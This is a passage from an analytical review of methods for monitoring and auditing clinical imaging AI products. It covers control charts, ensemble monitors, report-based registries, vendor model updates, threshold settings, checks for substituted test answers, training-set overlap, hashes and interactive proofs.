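At a flag rate of 22%, this gives 15%. If the number of patients treated for the disease has not risen to match, the hospital has reason to suspect the software. The American College of Radiology offers a calculator for the opposite problem, predicting how a commercial product will behave at a hospital's own prevalence.

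The flag rate also varies by chance. If the true rate is 18%, a month with 1,000 scans will usually produce a rate between 15.6% and 20.4%, so 22% would be unusual. With only 200 scans, the usual range widens to about 13% to 23%, which includes 22%.

### Control charts

A control chart adds up evidence scan by scan, so the hospital does not have to wait for the end of the month. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used such charts on two commercial chest X-ray products at two large NHS hospital trusts. For each finding, such as a collapsed lung, they first used early cases to predict how likely the product was to report it, given a patient's age and sex. The chart should then not raise an alarm merely because a clinic begins to see older patients, who have more disease.

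Each later scan changes a running total. If p is the predicted probability of a flag and the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds, a flagged scan adds log(2 / (1 + p)) and an unflagged scan subtracts log(1 + p). At p = 18%, a flagged scan adds 0.53 and an unflagged scan subtracts 0.17. The total is usually kept from falling below zero, so that a long period with few flags can't delay a later alarm. A second chart is used to detect a halving of the odds. Luis and colleagues set the limit at which the total counts as a signal by simulating 5,000 series with no change and choosing a value that about 5% of them crossed.

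A chart with these settings is unlikely to detect the rise from 18% to 22%. Doubling the odds would raise the flag rate to about 31%. Because 22% is closer to 18% than to 31%, the chart's total still falls slightly per scan on average. A hospital that wants to detect smaller changes has to set the chart for them, and it will then need more scans before an alarm.

Luis and colleagues found that the outputs of both products were stable for most findings. This is weak evidence that the charts work, because the researchers ran the products on old images, neither vendor updated its software during the study, and nobody introduced a fault to test the charts. The results also come from only one trust, because the platform keeps its raw data for 30 days and the researchers extracted the other trust's data too late. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

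### Changes in the images

A hospital can also monitor the images that go into the product, which requires neither diagnoses nor labels. Luis and colleagues passed each chest X-ray through RAD-DINO, a Microsoft network that turns an X-ray into a long list of numbers. They condensed each list into a few uncorrelated components and measured how far the image lay from the average:

T² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_k²

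Here z₁ is the image's distance from the average on the first component, in standard deviations, and z₂ through zₖ are the same measure for the remaining components. An image that is three standard deviations from the average on one component and average on the rest has a T² of 9.

An image counted as an outlier in the study if its T² exceeded a threshold slightly above the 90th percentile. A little under a tenth of images will therefore be outliers even when nothing has changed, so a hospital should look for a rise above that level. Most of the outliers in the study had image-quality problems that staff could correct. Flagging them is useful in itself, since a radiographer can retake a poor X-ray while the patient is still there.

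Image monitoring can help explain a change in the flag rate. If flags and outliers both increase in the week a new scanner arrives, the scanner is the likely cause. If the flag rate jumps while the images look the same as before, the software may have changed, for example through an update. But a rise in prevalence can produce a similar pattern. A small haemorrhage takes up a tiny part of a head scan, so twice as many haemorrhages might hardly change the average image.

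Monitoring the images can also raise false alarms, because a network can react to a new file format or a different border around the image, which need not affect the diagnosis. An alarm is a reason for the hospital to check the product's accuracy, which requires something to compare the labels with.

### Second opinions from other models

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five neural networks to detect bleeding in or around the brain, the same task as an FDA-cleared product they wanted to monitor. The product returns only a yes-or-no answer and the suspicious slices of the scan. All five networks read each scan alongside it, and the number that agree with the product serves as a measure of confidence in its answer. This method, called the Ensembled Monitoring Model, doesn't need access to the product's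 scores or weights. The final version of the paper appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025.

They tested it on 2,919 head CT scans, 1,315 of which showed a haemorrhage.

| | All five monitors agreed with the product | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Product right | 1,479 | 848 |
| Product wrong | 138 | 454 |

When all five monitors agreed with the product, it was wrong 8.5% of the time, compared with 35% when at least one disagreed. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reports that all five agreed with a wrong result in 4% of cases, which is 138 of all 2,919 scans. A hospital that relies on the monitors to find errors needs to know what share of the errors they miss. All five agreed with the product on 138 of its 592 errors, or 23%.

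Most of these errors were missed haemorrhages. The published counts imply that the product caught 783 of the 1,315 haemorrhages, about 60%, and wrongly flagged 60 of the 1,604 other scans.

If a radiologist took a second look whenever a single monitor disagreed with the product, there would be 1,302 extra reviews, about two thirds of them unnecessary. So Fang and colleagues set stricter rules. An alert goes out for a scan the product flags when at most two of the five monitors agree, and for a scan it doesn't flag only when all five disagree. The table gives the relative gain in the share of correct answers, assuming the radiologist is always right on a second look, and the rate of false alarms, meaning alerts about correct answers.

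| Prevalence | Gain, flagged scans | False alarms, flagged scans | Gain, unflagged scans | False alarms, unflagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that alerts on flagged scans are worthwhile at every prevalence, and that alerts on unflagged scans are worthwhile only at 30% prevalence. But their percentages for gains and false alarms have different bases. The gains are relative to the product's accuracy among flagged or unflagged scans, while the false alarms appear to be a share of all scans. The comparison changes when both are converted to numbers per 1,000 scans.

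| Prevalence | Flagged scans: errors corrected | Flagged scans: needless reviews | Unflagged scans: errors corrected | Unflagged scans: needless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 9 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | 10 | 4 or 5 | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 11 | 1 or 2 | 4 | 14 |

These figures are rough estimates from the published percentages and counts. At 5% prevalence, alerts on unflagged scans lead to three or four needless reviews for each haemorrhage they uncover. Many hospitals would accept that, because a missed haemorrhage can kill and a second look takes minutes. The real benefit is smaller, though, because radiologists read every scan anyway and would have found some of these haemorrhages without an alert.

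A hospital also has to know its own prevalence. The paper's results section associates a prevalence of 30% with emergency patients, but its methods section reports 6.5% in the emergency unit and 35% among inpatients. A hospital that chose its rules by department name could easily choose the wrong ones.

The monitors run without diagnoses but need many for training. Fang and colleagues used 18,370 labelled scans from a public competition, and according to the preprint, using more than about 10,000 brought diminishing returns. Carey's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* reports that in the final paper, 4,592 scans gave nearly the best results. At 5% prevalence, smaller networks trained on 918 scans also did well. A hospital would have to repeat this work for every disease it wants to monitor.

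*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitors' performance differed by sex, age and race. If disagreement is more common in one group, either the product or the monitors may be performing worse there. The paper also suggests tracking agreement over time to detect drift. In scans without a haemorrhage, however, agreement depended on the patient's age and how far the head was rotated, so a change in the hospital's patients could also lower it.

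### Estimating error rates from disagreement

The monitoring model indicates how much to trust a single answer. In 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that, under certain conditions, disagreement between two tests can also reveal the error rates of both without a reference standard.

Suppose a hospital runs its product and a second model on 1,000 scans from a ward and 1,000 from an outpatient clinic.

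| | Both flag | Only the product flags | Only the second model flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 223 | 117 | 87 | 573 |
| Clinic | 81 | 99 | 89 | 731 |

The four counts in each row add up to 1,000, so each row gives three independent numbers, six in total. There are also six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each model, and the prevalence in each population. With only one population, there would be three numbers for five unknowns, and no unique answer.

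To connect the counts to the unknowns, Hui and Walter assume that the two tests err independently. Among patients with the disease, a miss by one test makes a miss by the other no more likely, and the same holds for false alarms among healthy patients. If π is the prevalence, the share of scans that both models flag is then:

π × se₁ × se₂ + (1 − π) × (1 − sp₁) × (1 − sp₂)

Similar equations hold for the other columns. A computer can solve them, and here the product has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the second model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the prevalence is 30% on the ward and 10% in the clinic. (The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which "flagged" means healthy. Assuming that both models do better than chance excludes it.)

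The method also requires that the two prevalences differ and that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both places. The second requirement is doubtful if ward patients have larger haemorrhages than outpatients. But the assumption of independent errors is the most likely to fail with image classifiers, because the same scans are hard for all of them.

Suppose that 375 ward patients and 125 clinic patients actually have a haemorrhage, and that in a fifth of them it is so faint that both models treat the scan like a healthy one. The table would look the same. The calculation would still give sensitivities of 90% for the product and 80% for the second model, but the true values would be 74% and 66%, because the method counts the faint haemorrhages as healthy. Adding scans from a third hospital would not reveal the error, nor would adding a third model that treats faint haemorrhages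 the same way.

The monitoring study contains strong evidence that the monitors and the product share errors. If their errors had been independent, all five monitors would have flagged about the same share of haemorrhages whether or not the product had caught them. All five flagged 81% of the haemorrhages the product caught, but the published gains imply that all five flagged only about 19% of those it missed. Fang and colleagues say that the errors nobody noticed were mostly very subtle haemorrhages, or harmless features that closely resembled one. They don't know whether the product's developer trained it on the same public scans as the monitors. Shared training data could make the errors more alike.

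Products from different companies have similar difficulty with small haemorrhages. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions*, tested four products on the same 436 emergency scans in South Korea, 52 of which showed a haemorrhage. Sensitivity ranged from 85% to 92%. Every missed haemorrhage was small, and the median missed one had less than a twentieth of the volume of the median detected one.

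The study's miss rates imply that only about 23 of the 52 haemorrhages were small. If two products each missed eight of the 52 at random, they would have about one miss in common. If all their misses were among the 23 small ones, they would share nearly three, even if they erred independently within that group. The independence assumption can therefore fail even if Kim and colleagues did not find identical misses.

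Statisticians can add terms for shared errors to the model, but then there are more unknowns than counts, and estimating them requires outside information. A second test that fails for different reasons, such as an MRI scan or the patient's later medical record, is better, but hospitals that turn to this method tend to lack these.

### Radiologists' reports

In most hospitals, a radiologist's report already gives a human opinion on each scan. Reading thousands of reports by hand takes too long, so researchers use language models to extract the diagnosis. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) applies this approach to a commercial haemorrhage tool, using 29,766 head CT scans from 14 hospitals.

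Small extraction errors can greatly distort a product's measured performance when a disease is rare. For example, a product with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity might be used on 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a haemorrhage. If the language model mislabels 2% of the 950 normal reports as positive, perhaps because they mention an old haemorrhage, it adds 19 false cases to the 50 real ones. The product correctly clears about 18 of those 19 scans, but they are counted as misses, so its measured sensitivity drops to 67%.

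The overall rate of agreement can rise even when the product fails. In this example, the product agrees with correct reports on 94.8% of scans. If it broke down and stopped flagging anyone, agreement would rise to 95%. A hospital should therefore calculate agreement separately for scans with a positive report and scans with a negative one.

A harder problem is that radiologists usually see the product's answer before they finish the report. Suppose the product misses 20 of 100 haemorrhages and the radiologists confirm the 80 it flags. If they work carefully and find 18 of the missed 20, the product's sensitivity calculated from their reports is 80 out of 98, or 82%. If they come to trust the software and find only 10, the figure rises to 80 out of 90, or 89%. The product seems to improve because the radiologists are missing more haemorrhages. Brady and colleagues warn that radiologists may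 defer to the software more when they are tired or short-staffed.

Luis and colleagues looked for automation bias at two trusts. At each, four readers judged 180 chest X-rays over three months, 18 in each of ten sessions, and accepted or rejected the product's findings. Agreement with the product stayed level at one trust and rose at the other. The researchers take the rise as a sign of growing automation bias. That is plausible, but the readers may also have learned when the product was reliable. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody had established which of the accepted findings were correct. It would have helped to include some X-rays in each session for which the product's findings were known to be wrong.

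A hospital can avoid the problem for a while by running the product silently before it goes live. Radiologists then write their reports without seeing its answers, so the agreement rate gives an independent baseline. After launch, the hospital could withhold the product's answer on a random sample of scans until the radiologist has finished the report, if the delay is safe for the patient.

### A national registry and an accreditation programme

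The American College of Radiology compares products with reports on a national scale through its registry, Assess-AI, which opened in late 2024. The registry covers 12 uses of imaging AI, including the detection of haemorrhages, collapsed lungs and spinal fractures (American College of Radiology, 2026). Uptake started slowly. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were preparing to join.

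Hospitals send the registry the product's results, the text of the radiology reports, patient demographics, and scan details such as the equipment and protocol. They first remove identifying details other than the scan date. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* explain that a commercial language model reads each report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist reported a haemorrhage. The College calls the answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. Fees range from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of sites and radiologists.

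In return, hospitals can see how often the product agrees with the reports, and how that rate compares with similar hospitals and the national average. The comparison is with hospitals that use AI for the same purpose, but not necessarily the same product. The national dashboard described in the American College of Radiology's *Assess AI Report User Guide* pools all vendors, so the average could hide a fault in one company's product.

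The registry is good at connecting a change to its likely cause. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) gives the example of a scanner upgrade that is followed by a drop in agreement between the product and the report. The hospital can filter its results by scanner and software version, see that the drop affects only the upgraded machine, and raise it with the vendor. Staff can then use a tool that runs inside the hospital to open the scans on which the product and the report disagree and decide which was right.

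Without that last step, a disagreement shows only that either the product or the radiologist was probably wrong. The review also covers only disagreements, so it never finds a haemorrhage that both missed. Comparing results with other hospitals does not help, since their radiologists overlook the same faint haemorrhages. Only a random recheck or records of later diagnoses would find these cases.

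A single hospital is also limited by its small number of cases. If it performs 1,000 head scans a month and 50 show a haemorrhage, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% means five more misses. Overall agreement drops by half a percentage point, which is less than its normal monthly variation. Among the 50 scans with a haemorrhage, detections drop from 45 to 40, which is just large enough to notice.

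The College has also begun to assess hospitals themselves. Its earlier recognition scheme, ARCH-AI, relies on hospitals to attest that they follow good practice. On 1 December 2026 the College announced an accreditation programme, which will start with 10 pilot sites in early 2027. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), the programme will examine how a hospital governs its AI, protects data, connects the software to its other systems and trains its staff, and whether it tests products locally before use and monitors them afterwards. Hospitals will also have to keep an inventory of the AI they use. The programme covers some software that the FDA does not regulate as a medical device.

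Accreditation can reveal that a hospital has no inventory, or that nobody looks at its monitoring results. It does not measure a product's sensitivity, so an accredited hospital may still use software that misses many haemorrhages. Acceptance testing could do the most to fix this. If a hospital tests a product on its own patients before radiologists see the output, the software cannot influence their reports, and an expert can check the scans on which both the software and the radiologist found nothing.

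## Whether the tested model is the one patients get

A hospital's acceptance test applies to one version of the software, with the settings it had that day. Even a correct audit can mislead if the vendor later updates the product, if the hospital uses a different threshold, if someone replaces the model's answers with others during the test, or if the vendor had already trained the model on the test images. Labels can reveal some of these problems, but each needs its own check.

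### Updates under the same brand name

Vendors of tuberculosis screening software regularly release new versions without changing the product's name. Codlin, Vo and colleagues ran two versions of Lunit's product on X-rays from the same 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tested positive for tuberculosis (*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, 2025).

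| Version and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| Newer version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| Newer version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

At the old threshold, the newer version flagged 36% more people and found 17 more cases. A clinic that had planned its laboratory work around an audit of the older version could have run short of tests. Raising the threshold to 0.480 largely restored the old balance. Specificity was low throughout, partly because most people in the study had X-rays that a radiologist had already called abnormal. The newer version ranked patients slightly better, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.76, so even an improved model can cause problems if nobody resets the threshold.

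A model update can change individual answers while barely changing the totals. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a breast screening product that scores each examination from 1 to 10, on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Of 200 cancers that screening had missed and doctors later diagnosed, 90 had the top score with the older version and 89 with the newer one. An auditor comparing only these totals would miss that 23 cancers had gained the top score and 24 had lost it. Among 737 cancers found at screening, 58 gained it and 11 lost it. Across both groups, the update gave a net 46 more cancers the top score, although 35 lost it.

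An update can reach a hospital without a new regulatory review. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a vendor specifies changes in advance. Once the agency has authorised such a plan, the vendor can make those changes without a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) of the law firm Ballard Spahr explain. A hospital can ask to see the plan before buying, so it knows which changes to expect.

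### Which changes preserve a fairness result

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, a theoretical paper from January 2026, analyses a similar arrangement for fairness audits. The owner declares a set of models that the next version may come from. The auditor uses labels from the current model to look for models in the set with the same gap in flag rates as the current one, within a tolerance. The owner could switch to any of these, and the audit's finding on statistical parity would still hold for the same patient population.

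Models that pass this check can still differ in their error rates and in which group they flag more often. If an update raises the flag rate from 18% to 25% in both groups, the gap stays at zero even if every extra flag is a false alarm. An update can also reverse the gap, because the definition counts only its size. Changing the flag rates from 20% in group A and 15% in group B to 15% and 20% leaves the gap at five percentage points. After an update that preserves statistical parity, the auditor must still retest sensitivity and specificity in each group and check which group the software flags more often. A hospital with different patients must also retest statistical parity.

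The number of labelled images the method needs depends on how much the owner may change the model. For a finite list of models, it grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the sample size the paper gives as sufficient by about 60%. For an infinite set, it depends on how many different ways the models could treat the two groups, and if the number of ways has no limit, no sample is large enough. A promise to keep the same network and move the threshold only between 0.4 and 0.6 would therefore help an auditor far more than a promise that the next version will be a neural network of some kind.

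The method also needs more than label-only access, because the auditor has to run the candidate models. Its experiments used small tabular datasets on criminal defendants and school students. With 1,000 labelled cases, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on one dataset and 0.8 on the other. For imaging software, it is usually simpler to wait for the new version and test it.

### Resubmitting the same images

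An auditor can detect many updates by storing a set of images with their labels and submitting the images again later. This requires no diagnoses. If an update alters a share p of all labels, the chance that n randomly chosen images all keep their label is:

chance of missing the update = (1 − p)^n

An auditor using 300 images would miss an update that alters 1% of labels about 5% of the time. If the update alters only 0.1% of labels, the auditor needs about 3,000 images to achieve the same miss rate. The tuberculosis update changed at least 21% of labels at the old threshold, so an auditor using even 20 images would have missed it less than 1% of the time.

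A change in 1% of labels could lower sensitivity by 20 percentage points if 5% of patients have the disease and all the altered labels belong to them. A separate set of images from diseased patients is therefore worth keeping. With 14 such images, an auditor would miss a fall of this size less than 5% of the time.

The direction of the flips can also show whether the vendor changed more than the threshold. If the vendor has only lowered the threshold, some images gain a flag and none lose one. If flips go in both directions, something besides the threshold has changed, at least in software that uses one threshold for everybody. Results for the Transpara cancers changed in both directions, so no single new threshold could have restored the old result for every patient. If all flips go the same way, resetting the threshold might be enough, and the hospital can ask the vendor to try it.

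The model may have changed even if the stored images all get the same labels as before. Le Merrer and Tredan (2026), in *Fade to grey*, point out that a model with many parameters can keep its answers to an auditor's queries while changing its answers to other inputs. This could happen by accident if none of the stored images come from patients whom the update affects, or on purpose if the vendor knows which images the auditor will resubmit.

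### Different settings in the clinic

Two hospitals can run the same version of the software and get different labels if they set different thresholds. According to *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, users of an older version of Transpara could choose the score above which it marked a finding, with a default of 60 out of 100.

A vendor or hospital may also have to change the threshold soon after installation. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography software at two London screening services without letting it affect patient care. They had set the thresholds using images from 2016, seven years before the deployment. In the first weeks, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other,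 above their target. They adjusted the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Some of the fall may reflect differences between the women screened in the two periods, since recall rates varied considerably from week to week. The AUC was about the same as in their earlier study of stored images, so the software still ranked the images well. But a label-only audit of the first weeks would have tested the software at thresholds that the researchers soon changed.

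A model's results also depend on the imaging equipment. In the earlier study, the same Google software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* notes that most studies test one product at one site with one machine. A machine's images can also change when its manufacturer updates the imaging software, a problem that *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* examines in ultrasound.

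An auditor can check the settings by sending the test images along the hospital's normal route, from the image archive to the radiologist's screen, and comparing the resulting labels with those from the audit. This would reveal a different threshold but not a change in the scanner, because the stored images stay the same. To detect a scanner change, the hospital has to monitor new images, for example by counting outliers.

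### Answers substituted during the test

These checks assume that the software gives the same answers during an audit as it would for patients. Le Merrer and Tredan cite a car manufacturer whose vehicles emitted less when they detected a test, and argue that AI auditors should plan for similar behaviour.

Goyal and colleagues assumed honest answers in their experiment on fairness gaps, but they also studied whether an auditor could detect dishonest ones. They again used small synthetic classifiers, this time 1,500 of them. For each query, the auditor received either the classifier's real response or its response to a different input. The researchers trained an auditing network on about 1,050 of the classifiers to tell the two apart, then tested it on about 240 others, using the AUC to measure its performance.

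With labels alone, the AUC for detecting substituted classifiers stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing. Neither more queries (up to 1,400 per classifier) nor a larger auditing network helped. Access to the logit raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. The classifier's last hidden layer added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. With all of these, the average AUC was roughly 0.69, so many substitutions were still hard to detect.

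Labels were useless largely because of how the task was designed. The substitute was always a similar input with the opposite label, so a false answer was the reverse of the real one. The classifiers had learned different rules, so "flag" could be one classifier's real answer to a query and another's false answer. The auditing network had no correct diagnoses to compare with, and it could have spotted a false label only by learning how that particular classifier behaved.

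How much an auditor gains from deeper access also depends on the design. Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes whose logits were about as far from zero as the real ones. When they instead used the nearest input with the opposite label, the logits were close to zero, and an auditor who saw them could detect the substitutes almost perfectly.

A medical auditor usually has the diagnoses, so a vendor that reversed correct labels would only make its own product look worse. A dishonest vendor would be more likely to return better answers than hospitals get, perhaps from a larger and slower model. Comparing the answers with the diagnoses would not expose this substitution, because the answers would be right. The auditor could instead submit the same images through a hospital that the vendor does not associate with the audit, and look for labels that differ. The experiment involved no medical software,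 and the researchers created the dishonest responses themselves, so none of this is evidence that any medical vendor has substituted answers.

The comparison is easier if the auditor has an authentic copy of the model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, check online language models by comparing the service's answers with those of a copy they run themselves, using queries that do not look like a test. If an image classifier always gives the same label for the same file, the auditor can count the images on which the two copies disagree and needs no special statistics.

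### Images the model has already seen

A model often does better on its training images than on new ones. Suppose a fifth of an auditor's test images were in the training set, and the model labels 99% of these correctly but only 88% of the others. The audit would report an accuracy of about 90%, which is about two percentage points higher than the accuracy to expect on future patients.

Membership tests try to infer whether an image was in the training set. The simplest test treats every correctly labelled image as a training image. Li and Zhang (2021) explain in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* that this test cannot separate training images from new images that the model also labels correctly. In the example above, a correct label raises the chance that an image was in the training set only from 20% to 22%.

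Li and Zhang devised two better tests that still use only labels. One alters an image step by step until the model labels it differently. Training images tend to need larger alterations, because the model is more confident about them. The other test uses the model's labels to train a copy, then checks how well the copy's scores fit the image's correct label. On one classifier of everyday photographs, this test had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for the simple rule. Both tests rely on overfitting, where a model learns its training images too closely, and they work much less well on models whose developers took strong measures to prevent it.

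Even a good membership test is weak evidence about a single image. If it detects 80% of training images but wrongly flags 10% of new ones, and 5% of the auditor's images were in the training set, only about 30% of the flagged images were training images. A scan with a large, obvious haemorrhage may need a big alteration to change its label whether or not the vendor trained on it. Results for hundreds of images together are more useful. If images from a public dataset consistently need larger alterations than unpublished ones, the vendor may have trained on the public set, or the public images may just be clearer.

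Unpublished images avoid the question, as long as the vendor has not received them from the hospital. Images taken after the vendor has finished training are the safest. In *Training the diagnostic artificial intelligence in thyroid sonography*, the vendor had updated an ultrasound product with data from several sources, including the researchers' own. The researchers then ran the new version on their saved scans, some of which the vendor may have used for the update. The published totals imply that it agreed with the human assessor on 178 of 194 nodules, or 92%. In 23 new patients, it agreed on 32 of 33 nodules. The new patients provide cleaner evidence, though 33 nodules are too few for a precise estimate.

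An auditor who sends images to a vendor's server should assume that a later version of the model may have been trained on them. The auditor can still resend the same images to check whether the model's labels have changed, but needs new images to measure the later version's accuracy.

### What each remedy requires

Some remedies need only labels, while others need the vendor's files or its help.

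| Remedy | Access the auditor needs | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Resubmitting stored images | Labels from the product in use | Updates and different settings |
| Fresh, unpublished images | Labels | Training overlap |
| Sealed copy | A copy that runs without the vendor | Substituted answers and changes during the test |
| Comparing hashes | The tested files and the installed files | Later updates, and different settings if the hash covers them |
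| Interactive proof | Labels from a fixed model, and the vendor's full results | False reports of test results |

A sealed copy of the model runs on a computer that the auditor controls, like the offline server in the English eye screening study. The vendor can encrypt the weights so that the auditor cannot read them. Because the computer has no outside connection, the vendor cannot see the test images or replace an answer. But the test cannot show which version a hospital installs later.

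Version numbers help to match the tested model to the one patients get, but they are easy to get wrong. Codlin and colleagues give the newer Lunit version as 3.9.0.1 in most of their paper and as 3.9.1.0 in one place. Version numbers are also reliable only if the vendor changes them whenever the model changes.

A hash is more reliable. It is a short code that a standard program calculates from a file, and changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the code. The auditor publishes the hash of the tested model, and a hospital compares it with the hash of its own copy. If they match, the files are the same. The threshold may be in a separate settings file, which needs its own hash. A mismatch does not prove that the labels differ, since a new licence key inside the file would also change the hash. When the software runs on the vendor's server, the hospital has to trust the hash the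 vendor reports, so resubmitting images is a more useful check.

### Letting the vendor do most of the work

An interactive proof lets an auditor check a vendor's claim without repeating the whole evaluation. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a simple version based on spot checks. Suppose a vendor claims an error rate of 10%. The auditor sends 2,500 fresh images. The vendor runs the model on all of them, has experts diagnose each one, and reports which of the model's labels were wrong. The auditor confirms that the reported errors add up to about 10%, then repeats the evaluation on 150 of the images, chosen at random.

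If the true error rate on these images is 12%, the vendor must have misreported at least 50 of the 2,500 results. The 150 checks would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. In general, catching a claim that is off by g requires the vendor to run a number of evaluations proportional to 1/g² and the auditor to run a number proportional to 1/g, so halving g quadruples the vendor's work but only doubles the auditor's. The paper's more elaborate protocols mainly reduce how much data the two sides must exchange.

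In medical imaging, this would save expert time but would not reduce the number of patients needed for the audit. Couteau and colleagues prove that with real data the auditor still has to collect a number of fresh samples proportional to 1/g², unless the rate in question is close to 0% or 100%. A generator of synthetic images would reduce that number, but the result would apply to synthetic patients. Auditing fairness claims requires even more samples, because the tolerance has to shrink when a group is rare.

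The vendor's and auditor's experts may also disagree about diagnoses. The protocol for this case works only if g is more than twice their average disagreement. If they disagree on 3% of images, the method isn't guaranteed to catch a claim that is off by less than 6 percentage points.

The proof also assumes that the vendor fixes the model before learning which images the auditor will use. A sealed copy or a published hash could enforce this. The certificate covers only that model and that way of judging its answers, so any later change to the model requires a new certificate.
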